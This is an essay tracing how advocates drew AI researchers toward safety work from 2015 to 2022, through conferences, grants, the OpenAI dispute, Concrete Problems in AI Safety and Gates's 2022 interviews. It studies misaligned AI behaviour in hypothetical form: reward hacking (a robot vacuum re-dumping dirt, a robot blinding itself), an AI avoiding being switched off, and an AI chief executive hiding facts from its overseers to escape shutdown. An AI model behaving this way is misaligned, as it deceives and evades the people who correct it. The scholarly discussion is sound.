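A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The system can still do harm when the proof is correct, because $\phi$ may be false in the real world or $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

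The long-term half of the paper uses the same four headings for much more capable systems. Under validity, the cheating vacuum cleaner becomes an AI that manipulates its own reward signal. Under control, the problem of handing a car back to its driver becomes that of an AI that avoids being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. A reader who accepted the short-term problems had already accepted the structure of the long-term ones. I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion comes last, with a quotation from the 2009 panel describing its members' scepticism.

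For readers who doubted that human-level AI was coming, Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They added that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument amounts to the condition

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of a disaster, $r$ is the share of the risk that the research would remove, $L$ is the loss and $c$ is the cost. Russell and colleagues argue only that $p$ is not negligible. But an insurer reliably pays when a house burns down, whereas nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would help with machines that didn't yet exist. A sceptic could accept their point about $p$ and still think $r$ close to zero, which is roughly Ord's worry about nearsightedness. The reply is that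 $L$ is so large, and a few million dollars so little, that even a tiny $r$ would do. That may be right, but it would also justify research on a great many other disasters that nobody can quite rule out.

### Did the guests change their minds?

Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, the institute's review of its year, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". The first claim is about how many AI researchers in general were thinking about safety, and the second is about how many guests at one conference signed a letter, so together they don't show a mass conversion.

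The part about signatures is nearly true. Of the 75 people in the booklet, 63 appear among the earliest signers that AI Magazine printed. The other twelve include Sutton, the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Google's general counsel. Some may have signed later, and the general counsel may have had professional reasons not to sign. Still, Sutton was the most eminent reinforcement learning researcher at the conference, and he is not on the list even though the letter was mild.

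Many of the guests already worked on AI safety for a living, including the twenty or so people from the four institutes. Russell and Legg were also already concerned about it. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College had just finished a book on the technological singularity, and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had written one called *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Guests such as Mitchell, Poggio and Rossi might have been new to the subject, but without a survey from before and after the conference, nobody can say how much their views changed.

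One guest, Selman, did describe his views in public within days. He had helped to organise the conference, spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion and contributed to both documents. He told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought people who had worked in AI for twenty or thirty years understood better than newcomers how hard it is to scale systems up. He said a "few people" might usefully try to define the superintelligence problem, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was also alarmed that reporters had written about little except superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

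Dietterich was similarly careful. When the institute announced its grants that July, he welcomed them on behalf of AAAI, but he told Etopia News (2015) that a news report on them was spreading misleading ideas about AI. He had signed the letter and was about to receive one of the grants, so he had no obvious motive to play down the danger, except perhaps to protect his field's reputation.

The clearest evidence from the conference itself is that eminent people there supported safety research but thought the alarming version of the argument was overblown. Measured against the four levels of success, the conference won attention and much endorsement. It probably changed what researchers were willing to say in front of each other more than what they expected to happen.

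### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. His explanation, as quoted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), began "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he said that he agreed with them. Musk had worried about AI before the conference and already advised the Cambridge centre, so the conference did not convert him, but the letter gave him a list of respectable scientists who wanted the research. His gift was about ten times the annual budget of either the Berkeley or the Oxford institute. It also undid some of the reassurance the letter had given. Popular Science had just told its readers that the institute felt no particular urgency about superintelligence, and had to add an update admitting that it might have underplayed that urgency.

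The institute set aside $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy, a funder that then worked closely with GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total awarded as $6.5 million. The institute's annual report gives it as $7.1 million, though the awards listed there add up to about $6.7 million.

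| Lead researcher | Project | Award | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 | AI risk |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral reasoning | $342,727 | AI in general; already a safety advocate |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 | AI risk |
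| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 | Theoretical computer science; blogged about AI |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | Safety constraints and ethics in collective decisions | $275,000 | Constraints and preferences |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Anomaly detection and explanation | $200,000 | Machine learning |
| David Parkes, Harvard | Mechanism design for AI architectures | $200,000 | Economics and computer science |
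| Bart Selman, Cornell | What computational complexity implies for scaling up AI | $24,950 | Reasoning and planning |

More than a quarter of the money went to four grants at organisations that already worked on existential risk or were close to people who did: one for Bostrom's centre, shared by Oxford and Cambridge, two for projects at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one for a project at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the other awards went to university computer scientists. Selman received one of the smallest, to study the objection he had put to Popular Science. Only 14 of the 37 lead researchers are in the conference booklet, so many of the recipients had not been to San Juan.

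Applying for a grant is weak evidence of a change of mind, since academics apply for most of the money they can get. The size of the grants also limited how much researchers could change their work. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which was less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. GiveWell reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the sums were too small to justify the work of applying. It also reported that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep networks, the technology behind the systems people now worry about, appear in only one of the 37 project titles.

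Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after a year and a half. The institute's staff read the review before publication, and several people at the funder had friends or former colleagues among the applicants, so the review's doubts are more credible than its praise. The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and judged nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) who would probably have done something similar anyway. At least some of six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead without the grants. By then the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended.

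The reviewers had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research without changing it. They named nobody, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which projects fit that description. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for example, received $200,000 to speed up the verification of AI-based physical systems. Russell and colleagues had cited his earlier work in this area as highly relevant to safety. If they were right, a grant to continue it was money well spent, even though it didn't redirect anyone's research.

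Some of the clearest later effects came through Russell. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, contacted him partly because of the open letter, and he persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy then paid to establish his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on value alignment. Its listed collaborators included Selman, even though he had thought superintelligence was a job for a few people. Another was Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, also a grantee, whose award was for work on AI threats to the financial system.

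Several younger or less prominent people also stayed in AI safety. Christiano's $50,000 grant funded work on AI systems that act as a human overseer would have told them to, without having to ask each time. He later spent years on OpenAI's alignment team. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student, used grant money for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 paid for roughly another year of a part-time researcher at her project. The project went on to run the main surveys of AI researchers' views on risk. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for eleven proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants.

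Most of these people were interested in AI safety before the conference, and the grants gave them time to work on it and a respectable line on their CVs. There is much less evidence that the grants had a lasting effect on what eminent newcomers worked on. Selman and Wellman are the most likely examples, but a list of collaborators doesn't show how much time each professor spent on the subject.

### The dispute over OpenAI

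In December 2015, eleven months after the conference, Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, announced a new AI laboratory, OpenAI. Musk played a pivotal part in recruiting Sutskever from Google, according to Fortune (2023). Musk and Sutskever had both attended the San Juan conference and signed the letter.

About six years later Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and that its harm outweighed anything else the people involved had done in their lives. Readers on the forum LessWrong debated the charge in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One critic of the company argued that it had created a need to coordinate two leading laboratories instead of one. The critic also said that OpenAI had drawn in competitors by publishing its methods, and had encouraged a belief that everyone should share their AI research.

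OpenAI's founders had presented openness as the safe choice. They said the organization would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread". In an email to Musk quoted by The Verge Today (2024), Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world while its staff earned startup-like pay.

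*Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded, compared the OpenAI founders' plan to share powerful AI with everyone to mailing every household instructions for a nuclear bomb so that no country could monopolise the weapon. If nobody has solved alignment, sharing powerful AI spreads the danger, and if somebody has, the hard part is already over. The argument is strong against the openness the founders advertised. It has less force against what OpenAI became, since the company later stopped releasing its most capable models for anyone to copy.

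There is good evidence that the launch made AI laboratories compete harder for staff. That December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk has said poaching Sutskever largely ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page, although another Fortune (2023) article reported that the two also disagreed about the direction of AI.

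It is less clear what cooperation the launch could have broken. Guests from DeepMind, Google and the startup Vicarious had attended the same talks and signed the same letter, but the letter did not commit any company to share results, limit its work or wait for others. Several laboratories were already competing in 2015, including Facebook's, whose head, LeCun, signed the letter. One LessWrong reader doubted that cooperation would have lasted even without OpenAI. Another asked why OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-3 in 2020 was a worse escalation than DeepMind's announcement of its Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016.

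Money later did a lot to intensify the race, and that had little to do with OpenAI's launch. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer its leaders, including Musk, had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. Any laboratory that reached the same conclusion would have needed to raise similar sums. OpenAI very likely brought the race forward, but nobody has shown that DeepMind and its rivals would otherwise have held back together.

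The conference may have helped bring about OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever spent three days there among people who thought AI could be the most important technology in history, and within the year they had joined a company to build it. Before the launch, Altman hosted a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss the idea. Musk and Sutskever attended, as did Christiano and Amodei, two of the people most concerned with safety. No published evidence shows that anyone recruited Sutskever in San Juan, and Musk was already worried about AI before the conference. But these people took the danger seriously and decided to respond by building the technology themselves, as critics of outreach had feared.

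## Academic workshops and the 2017 Asilomar conference

The San Juan conference reached only the people invited to it. In 2015 and 2016, advocates of AI safety also went to meetings where AI researchers already presented their work. According to Conn, Stuart Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at AAAI's annual conference later in January 2015. That July, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute ran a stall at a large machine learning conference and talked to hundreds of researchers about safety.

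Academics judge a topic partly by whether they can publish papers on it, so the persuaders had to describe the danger as a set of research problems. Russell did this by comparing AI to civil engineering. In a 2016 podcast (Conn's *Transcript*), the risk researcher Seth Baum recalled Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. On this view, safety is part of doing the job competently, and a researcher can care about it without any opinion on superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers have learned a great deal from bridges that fell down, while the persuaders feared an AI failure that might leave nobody to learn from it.

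### The NIPS symposium

Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, drew almost 4,000 people to Montreal in December 2015, nearly twice as many as the year before. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organised a six-hour symposium there on the social effects of machine learning, with help from the Future of Life Institute. Their announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), listed privacy, military robotics, employment and legal liability as the symposium's main subjects. The organisers warned in it that researchers must join the public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought had happened in genetic engineering. The announcement did not mention superintelligence, although one of the three panels was about when human-level AI might arrive.

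Andrew Ng of Baidu had once compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krakovna (2015) reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that he had changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. Ng argued that even the best forecasters can't see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that anyone so uncertain can't rule out human-level AI within twenty years. Shanahan was right, because Ng's premise doesn't support his confidence that the danger is remote.

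Yann LeCun of Facebook compared the route to human-level AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden behind them. He also said that AI would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and that he could think of no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. This doesn't answer Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an AI such an instinct without anyone building it in.

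Shane Legg of DeepMind gave the audience problems to work on, including goal stability (whether a system that modifies itself keeps its original goals), interruptibility (whether people can reliably stop it) and containment (how to run it where it can do no damage). The list left out Legg's reason for thinking the work mattered, and a doctoral student could start on any of the problems without deciding when superintelligence would arrive or whether it would kill anyone.

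Conn (2015), who worked for the institute that had helped to organise the symposium, concluded in *The AI Wars* that participants disagreed mostly about when to start safety work, and much less about whether to do it. Because they disputed the timing, their agreement was weaker than it sounds. Ng said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it, so his endorsement committed him to no work.

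AAAI's February 2016 conference included a workshop on AI, ethics and safety. The most contested talk, according to Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, was Toby Walsh's "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". Walsh, an Australian AI professor who campaigned against autonomous weapons, expected superintelligent machines but doubted that they would improve themselves explosively. He argued that each generation might gain only half as much as the one before, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, progress would level off. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how far above human ability the limit would be. Members of the audience objected loudly. Eleven researchers with Musk-funded grants spent the afternoon on technical work, such as how to stop someone from fooling an image recogniser with changes too small for people to see.

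### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, did more than anyone else to put the concern into terms that machine learning researchers would accept. He told Baum that his interest came from failures in systems he had worked with or near. A speech recogniser trained on clear, unaccented American English performed terribly on accented or noisy speech, and Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that existed. By his own account, then, his interest in safety came mostly from working AI systems, while the earlier writers gave him ideas that he thought needed to be restated in terms of such systems.

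*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. It described five problems, each with an example about an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
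| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Asking people about every decision costs too much | Throw away something its owner wanted |
| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the one it learned in | Use harsh factory methods in an office |

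The San Juan statement of priorities already had a vacuum cleaner that cheated. The new paper added more detail on methods, and suggested experiments for each problem. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. In simplified form, its reward becomes

$$R'(s_t) = R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the distance between the present state $s_t$ and a baseline $b_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot will resist every change, including changes people make. A better baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Designers also have to choose $d$, and a poor choice could treat a spinning fan as constant major change.

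Another idea was to penalise the robot for having too much influence, using a quantity from information theory called empowerment. It measures how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. A button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A graduate student could try to fix any of these failures.

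Amodei and his co-authors set aside catastrophic scenarios, writing that such extreme cases were unnecessary and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described the Oxford and Berkeley institutes as part of a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". An AI that prevents people from switching it off was central to Bostrom's argument, but the paper mentions the idea only in passing, with references to other people's work.

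Amodei defended this as a difference over tactics. He thought science advances when researchers can repeatedly test a system, find part of a problem and change something. He also thought that reward hacking and side effects in a system more powerful than people would lead to the scenarios Bostrom described, so work on these problems in weaker systems should help with more powerful ones. That is plausible, but testing and correcting works only if the failures show up in tests and do limited damage. Bostrom worried about a system that behaves well until nobody can correct it. The paper mentions a mild version of this, a robot that hides from people so that they can't show it new messes, but doesn't develop it.

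Still, the paper persuaded people whom Bostrom's version had not. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had publicly attacked long-term worries, said, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought sceptics had mostly disliked the subject's vagueness, and that they responded to a problem they could write a paper on. By August he had moved to OpenAI, where several people had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

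The acknowledgements are also some evidence against what Tallinn had heard about Google Brain, that its culture discouraged talk of safety. Three of the paper's six authors worked there. They thanked the group for a supportive environment and its head, Jeff Dean, for helpful discussions. Both descriptions may be partly true, since a group can welcome research on reward hacking and still find talk of extinction embarrassing.

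### The White House and Carnegie Mellon

On 28 June 2016, six days after Olah's announcement, Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh. It was one of five public workshops on AI that the White House arranged that year. Its organisers wrote in the university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that many technical leaders thought doubts about safety were now the main limit on using AI. Their example was a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night.

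On this view, safety research helps companies sell AI, and engineers have good reason to welcome it. The view leaves out the possibility that some systems might be too dangerous to build. Spice (2016) reported in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* that William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, wanted safety "without too much compromise to functionality".

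The day before, Carnegie Mellon University held a smaller technical meeting. The speakers included Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Amodei and Richard Mallah, whose inclusion gave the Future of Life Institute a place on an ordinary academic programme (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*, 2016). Conn, who watched four of the White House events, noticed that researchers kept insisting that the focus should be only on short-term issues. But when they described their own work, they talked about control, transparency and bias, which also matter for more advanced AI.

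That October the National Science and Technology Council published the government's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council reprinted the cleaning robot's five problems almost in full. It also wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near- and medium-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute nevertheless called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

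The council could treat the two sets of policies as the same only because it expected general AI to be at least decades away, which would give work on present-day security and safety time to develop further. A government that believed in the danger and expected general AI in ten years would have funded alignment research at once and watched the leading laboratories closely. The persuaders had therefore got their technical problems into a White House document, but had not convinced the council that those problems were urgent.

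### Five days at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where Horvitz and Selman's sceptical panel had met in 2009. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 attendees, about twice the number at San Juan. They included Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, whom the San Juan booklet does not list, and the sceptics Ng and Etzioni. Geoffrey Hinton is not on the list. The institute again restricted reports of who said what, but this time it published many of the talks with the speakers' permission.

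The first two days, 4 and 5 January, were a workshop for the researchers with Musk-funded grants. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* groups their talks by problem. Several people offered competing answers to the same question, such as how a system can recognise that it is in an unfamiliar setting. Thomas Dietterich proposed a second algorithm to watch the first, Fuxin Li wanted the system never to extrapolate, and Brian Ziebart wanted it to assume the worst case that fitted its data. Rival methods for a shared problem are a good sign that a subject has become a research field. The workshop also covered the original worry, in a panel on what could go wrong with general AI that included Yudkowsky, Amodei and the Stanford professor Percy Liang.

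Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, picked out one technical idea that connected the two kinds of problem in his Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. Most reinforcement learning systems treat their reward as the thing to maximise. A system could instead treat it as evidence about what people want, and remain uncertain about what that is. Such a system might let a person switch it off, because the person may have information about human values that the system lacks. The technical people he heard thought this possible, but only if researchers rebuilt reinforcement learning from the ground up. If they were right, that is a good argument against waiting, because a field's foundations are easier to change before everyone has built on them.

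The main conference ran from 6 to 8 January and followed the San Juan pattern. It began with economics and law, then covered human-level AI on Saturday morning and superintelligence that afternoon. Alexander thought this order let guests tell their friends that they had come to hear about Go players who had lost their jobs to machines, and had listened to Elon Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be nearby.

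After talks by Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn, a nine-person panel on superintelligence discussed what would happen if researchers succeeded in building human-level general AI, and what its members would like to happen. The nine were Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers, Musk, Tallinn, Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Russell, the writer Sam Harris and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The best-known sceptics sat on other panels, LeCun and Etzioni on the morning's and Ng on one about jobs. The superintelligence panel could show the audience that prominent people took the subject seriously, but it did little to test their arguments, because it lacked these sceptics and started from the assumption that researchers would succeed.

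### Twenty-three principles

The conference also produced a list of principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. Staff collected existing views on how to manage AI and reduced them to a draft by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and rewrote the draft. Small groups at Asilomar then argued over the wording, added new principles and sometimes produced several versions of the same one. Finally, the institute surveyed all the guests on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

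With a threshold that high, a small minority could veto a principle. If all of the roughly 155 people on the list voted, sixteen objections were enough. Any principle that asserted a near or likely danger would have failed, and those that survived were mostly statements a sceptic could accept.

The Asilomar principles named dangers that the 2015 letter had left out. One principle called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another said developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and a third said teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January, according to CSER (2017). The 2015 letter had gathered far more signatures, but over most of a year.

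### The postdoc and the professor

One of the best-received talks at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. According to Alexander, the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of the subject from his professor and later learned that the professor had been studying it in secret too.

This is a small case of pluralistic ignorance. Each man kept silent because he took the other's silence for disapproval. Better arguments would not have helped, because both men were already persuaded. One conversation would have been enough, but whoever started it risked his reputation, and the postdoc also risked his job. The story reached Alexander's readers third-hand, with no names, and is not evidence of how common such pairs were, but it fits what Russell had reported about his senior colleagues.

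A public event creates common knowledge, which private reassurance can't do. Common knowledge means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the organisers had written privately to each guest to say that most of the others supported safety research, a guest would not have known whether the others had received the same letter, and might still have kept quiet. When a whole room applauds a talk about breaking the taboo, everyone hears the applause and sees the others hearing it.

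Alexander also noticed this weakness. In his account, the meeting made it common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, and it could have done so even if many guests did not value it.

### How a few speakers can release many

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that explains both effects. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 researchers attend a conference, and 60 of them privately think safety research is worthwhile.

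| Number of researchers | Private view | Will speak up once this many have |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Support | 0 |
| 8 | Support | 5 |
| 20 | Support | 10 |
| 30 | Support | 25 |
| 40 | Do not support | Never |

Let $N(x)$ be the number of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower. If $x_t$ people support the research openly at one moment, the number at the next is

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t)$$

and the process stops when $N(x) = x$. Before the conference, the two people with a threshold of zero speak up. Nobody else has a threshold as low as two, so $N(2) = 2$ and the number stays there. The other 58 supporters look around, count two eccentrics and keep quiet.

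Now the organisers persuade three of the eight people in the second row to speak on stage, which makes five open supporters. The other five people in that row then join them, bringing the total to $N(5) = 10$. Ten is enough for the next row, so the total rises to $N(10) = 30$, and then to $N(30) = 60$. All 58 silent supporters have come forward without anyone changing their mind. If the organisers had found only two speakers, there would have been four open supporters, one too few to bring in anybody else. Granovetter's main point was that groups with almost identical views can behave completely differently.

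The model also gives a reason to seek eminent researchers' support. If hearing one famous scientist counts as much as hearing three ordinary colleagues, one speech by that scientist would have been enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody measured anyone's threshold at Asilomar.

The same process can make agreement look wider than it is. Suppose the conference publishes a statement, and the 40 unconvinced researchers will sign it once 50 others have, because signing is easy and refusing looks irresponsible. The count then goes from 60 to 100, and support appears unanimous. Or suppose only the first ten people in the table believe in the research, and the next 50 have the same thresholds because they want to fit in or hope for a grant. The count still goes from 2 to 5, 10, 30 and 60, as it did among sincere supporters. An observer could tell sincere supporters from the rest only with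 an anonymous poll, or by waiting to see who spends time on the research after the conference.

### Were the principles platitudes?

Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them. The signers' own comments partly support his view. The philosopher Patrick Lin signed, but asked who could possibly object to the principle that AI should be safe. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he also pointed out that "beneficial" means different things to different people, and that calling for efforts "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact gives little guidance on how much effort to make. He imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. That comes to about 75 expected deaths among the 7.5 billion people then alive, which would justify a modest effort. Someone who also counts all the generations that would never be born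 could sign the same principle and think it justifies almost any effort.

Another principle was that, because there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but disliked what he took to be an implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job loss and terrorists using AI than about a machine deciding by itself to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, the researcher who had classified types of scepticism about AI risk, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Bengio signed too, and stressed the danger of people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. Nothing in these comments suggests that Weld or Bengio had come to share Bostrom's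 view.

However, the principles can't have been entirely empty. Alexander's girlfriend told him that people at some of the other tables nearly came to blows over the wording.

The best reply to the criticism is that the organisers didn't need to change the sceptics' minds. Researchers who already cared about AI safety needed to know that it was safe to say so. Even vague principles could show them this, as long as the principles named the subject and respected people publicly supported them. Ng, LeCun and Etzioni helped these researchers just by attending. A postdoc could now tell a doubtful supervisor that the head of Facebook's AI laboratory had spent a weekend at a conference that devoted an afternoon to superintelligence.

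That reply depends on how many silent supporters there were, and there is little evidence for them, mainly Russell's private conversations, the story of the postdoc and the professor, and the concern that the most-cited researchers showed in the 2012–2013 survey. If there were few such supporters, Asilomar mostly gave journalists and funders an exaggerated idea of how much researchers agreed.

Other developments could also have made researchers more willing to talk. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol ten months before the conference, and guests at Asilomar discussed how much stronger it had become since. Safety research was also growing before they arrived. In the Future of Life Institute's review of 2016, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that AI safety was turning from tiny communities that barely spoke to each other into "an actual research field". The grants and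 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably contributed to that change.

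## One-to-one conversations and their measured effects, 2018 to 2022

Most of what is known about Tallinn's conversations with AI researchers comes from his own memory. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Germany, came closest in this period to measuring the effects of persuasion. In 2022 Gates put the same arguments to 97 AI researchers, recorded their answers and wrote to most of them months later to ask whether anything had changed. Gates also tested introductory readings on a smaller group. Hobbhahn described several years of his own conversations with academics.

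### Ninety-seven paid interviews

Gates held the interviews by video in February and March 2022, and each took 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates emailed them out of the blue and offered to pay them. In the email, Gates asked about productive researchers' views of AI and the future of the field, and later said that the email "notably didn't mention AI safety".

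Leaving the subject out of the invitations helped, because people who disliked it had no reason to refuse. But usually fewer than 5% of the researchers contacted at random replied, and those who did were not a random sample. Gates thought they were unusually friendly or wanted the money.

Most of the interviewees were at the start of their careers. Their median age was 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Only three were full professors. The median h-index was 8, meaning a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each.

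Gates followed a script. Interviewees described their own work, then the benefits and risks they saw in AI, then the world as they imagined it in fifty years or more. Gates next pointed out that in ten years the field had gone from AlexNet, the image recogniser that started the deep learning boom in 2012, to the language model GPT-3, and asked whether AI would ever be able to do every job that people do now. After that came a story about an AI chief executive, which Gates used to make two arguments:

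- The alignment problem: the owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics, so a highly intelligent system will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous.
- Instrumental incentives: people must approve the AI's plans after reading a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain facts make them shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal.

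Gates asked interviewees whether each argument was valid before asking whether they had heard of AI safety or AI alignment. The interviewees therefore judged the arguments before Gates told them about the community that had produced them.

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| AI able to do all current jobs will happen | 73 of 97 |
| The alignment argument is valid | 55 of 95 |
| The instrumental incentives argument is valid | 55 of 91 |
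| Has heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Has heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Might be interested in working on alignment | 13 of 55 |

These figures overstate agreement with the arguments, because the first three rows count anyone who agreed at any point in the conversation. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting. Among academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments.

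The most common reply to the alignment argument was that researchers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI. Others said that testing would catch the failures, that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that people are badly aligned with each other too. Interviewees mostly answered the second argument by saying that nobody would give an AI a goal that had this effect, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. The memo story already includes supervision, and the AI in it deceives its supervisors. Seventeen people said they worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven said humanity faced other threats at least as serious.

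Gates asked only 55 people about working on alignment and tended to skip those who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Of the 13 who showed some interest, nearly all wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Those who declined often said it was not their problem, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

### A neuroscientist who agreed and did nothing

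On 24 March Gates talked to a computational neuroscientist, and later published the transcript anonymously as *Interview with cvgig* (2022). The neuroscientist's main worries about AI were surveillance and automated weapons. The neuroscientist thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause society to collapse in the next fifty years.

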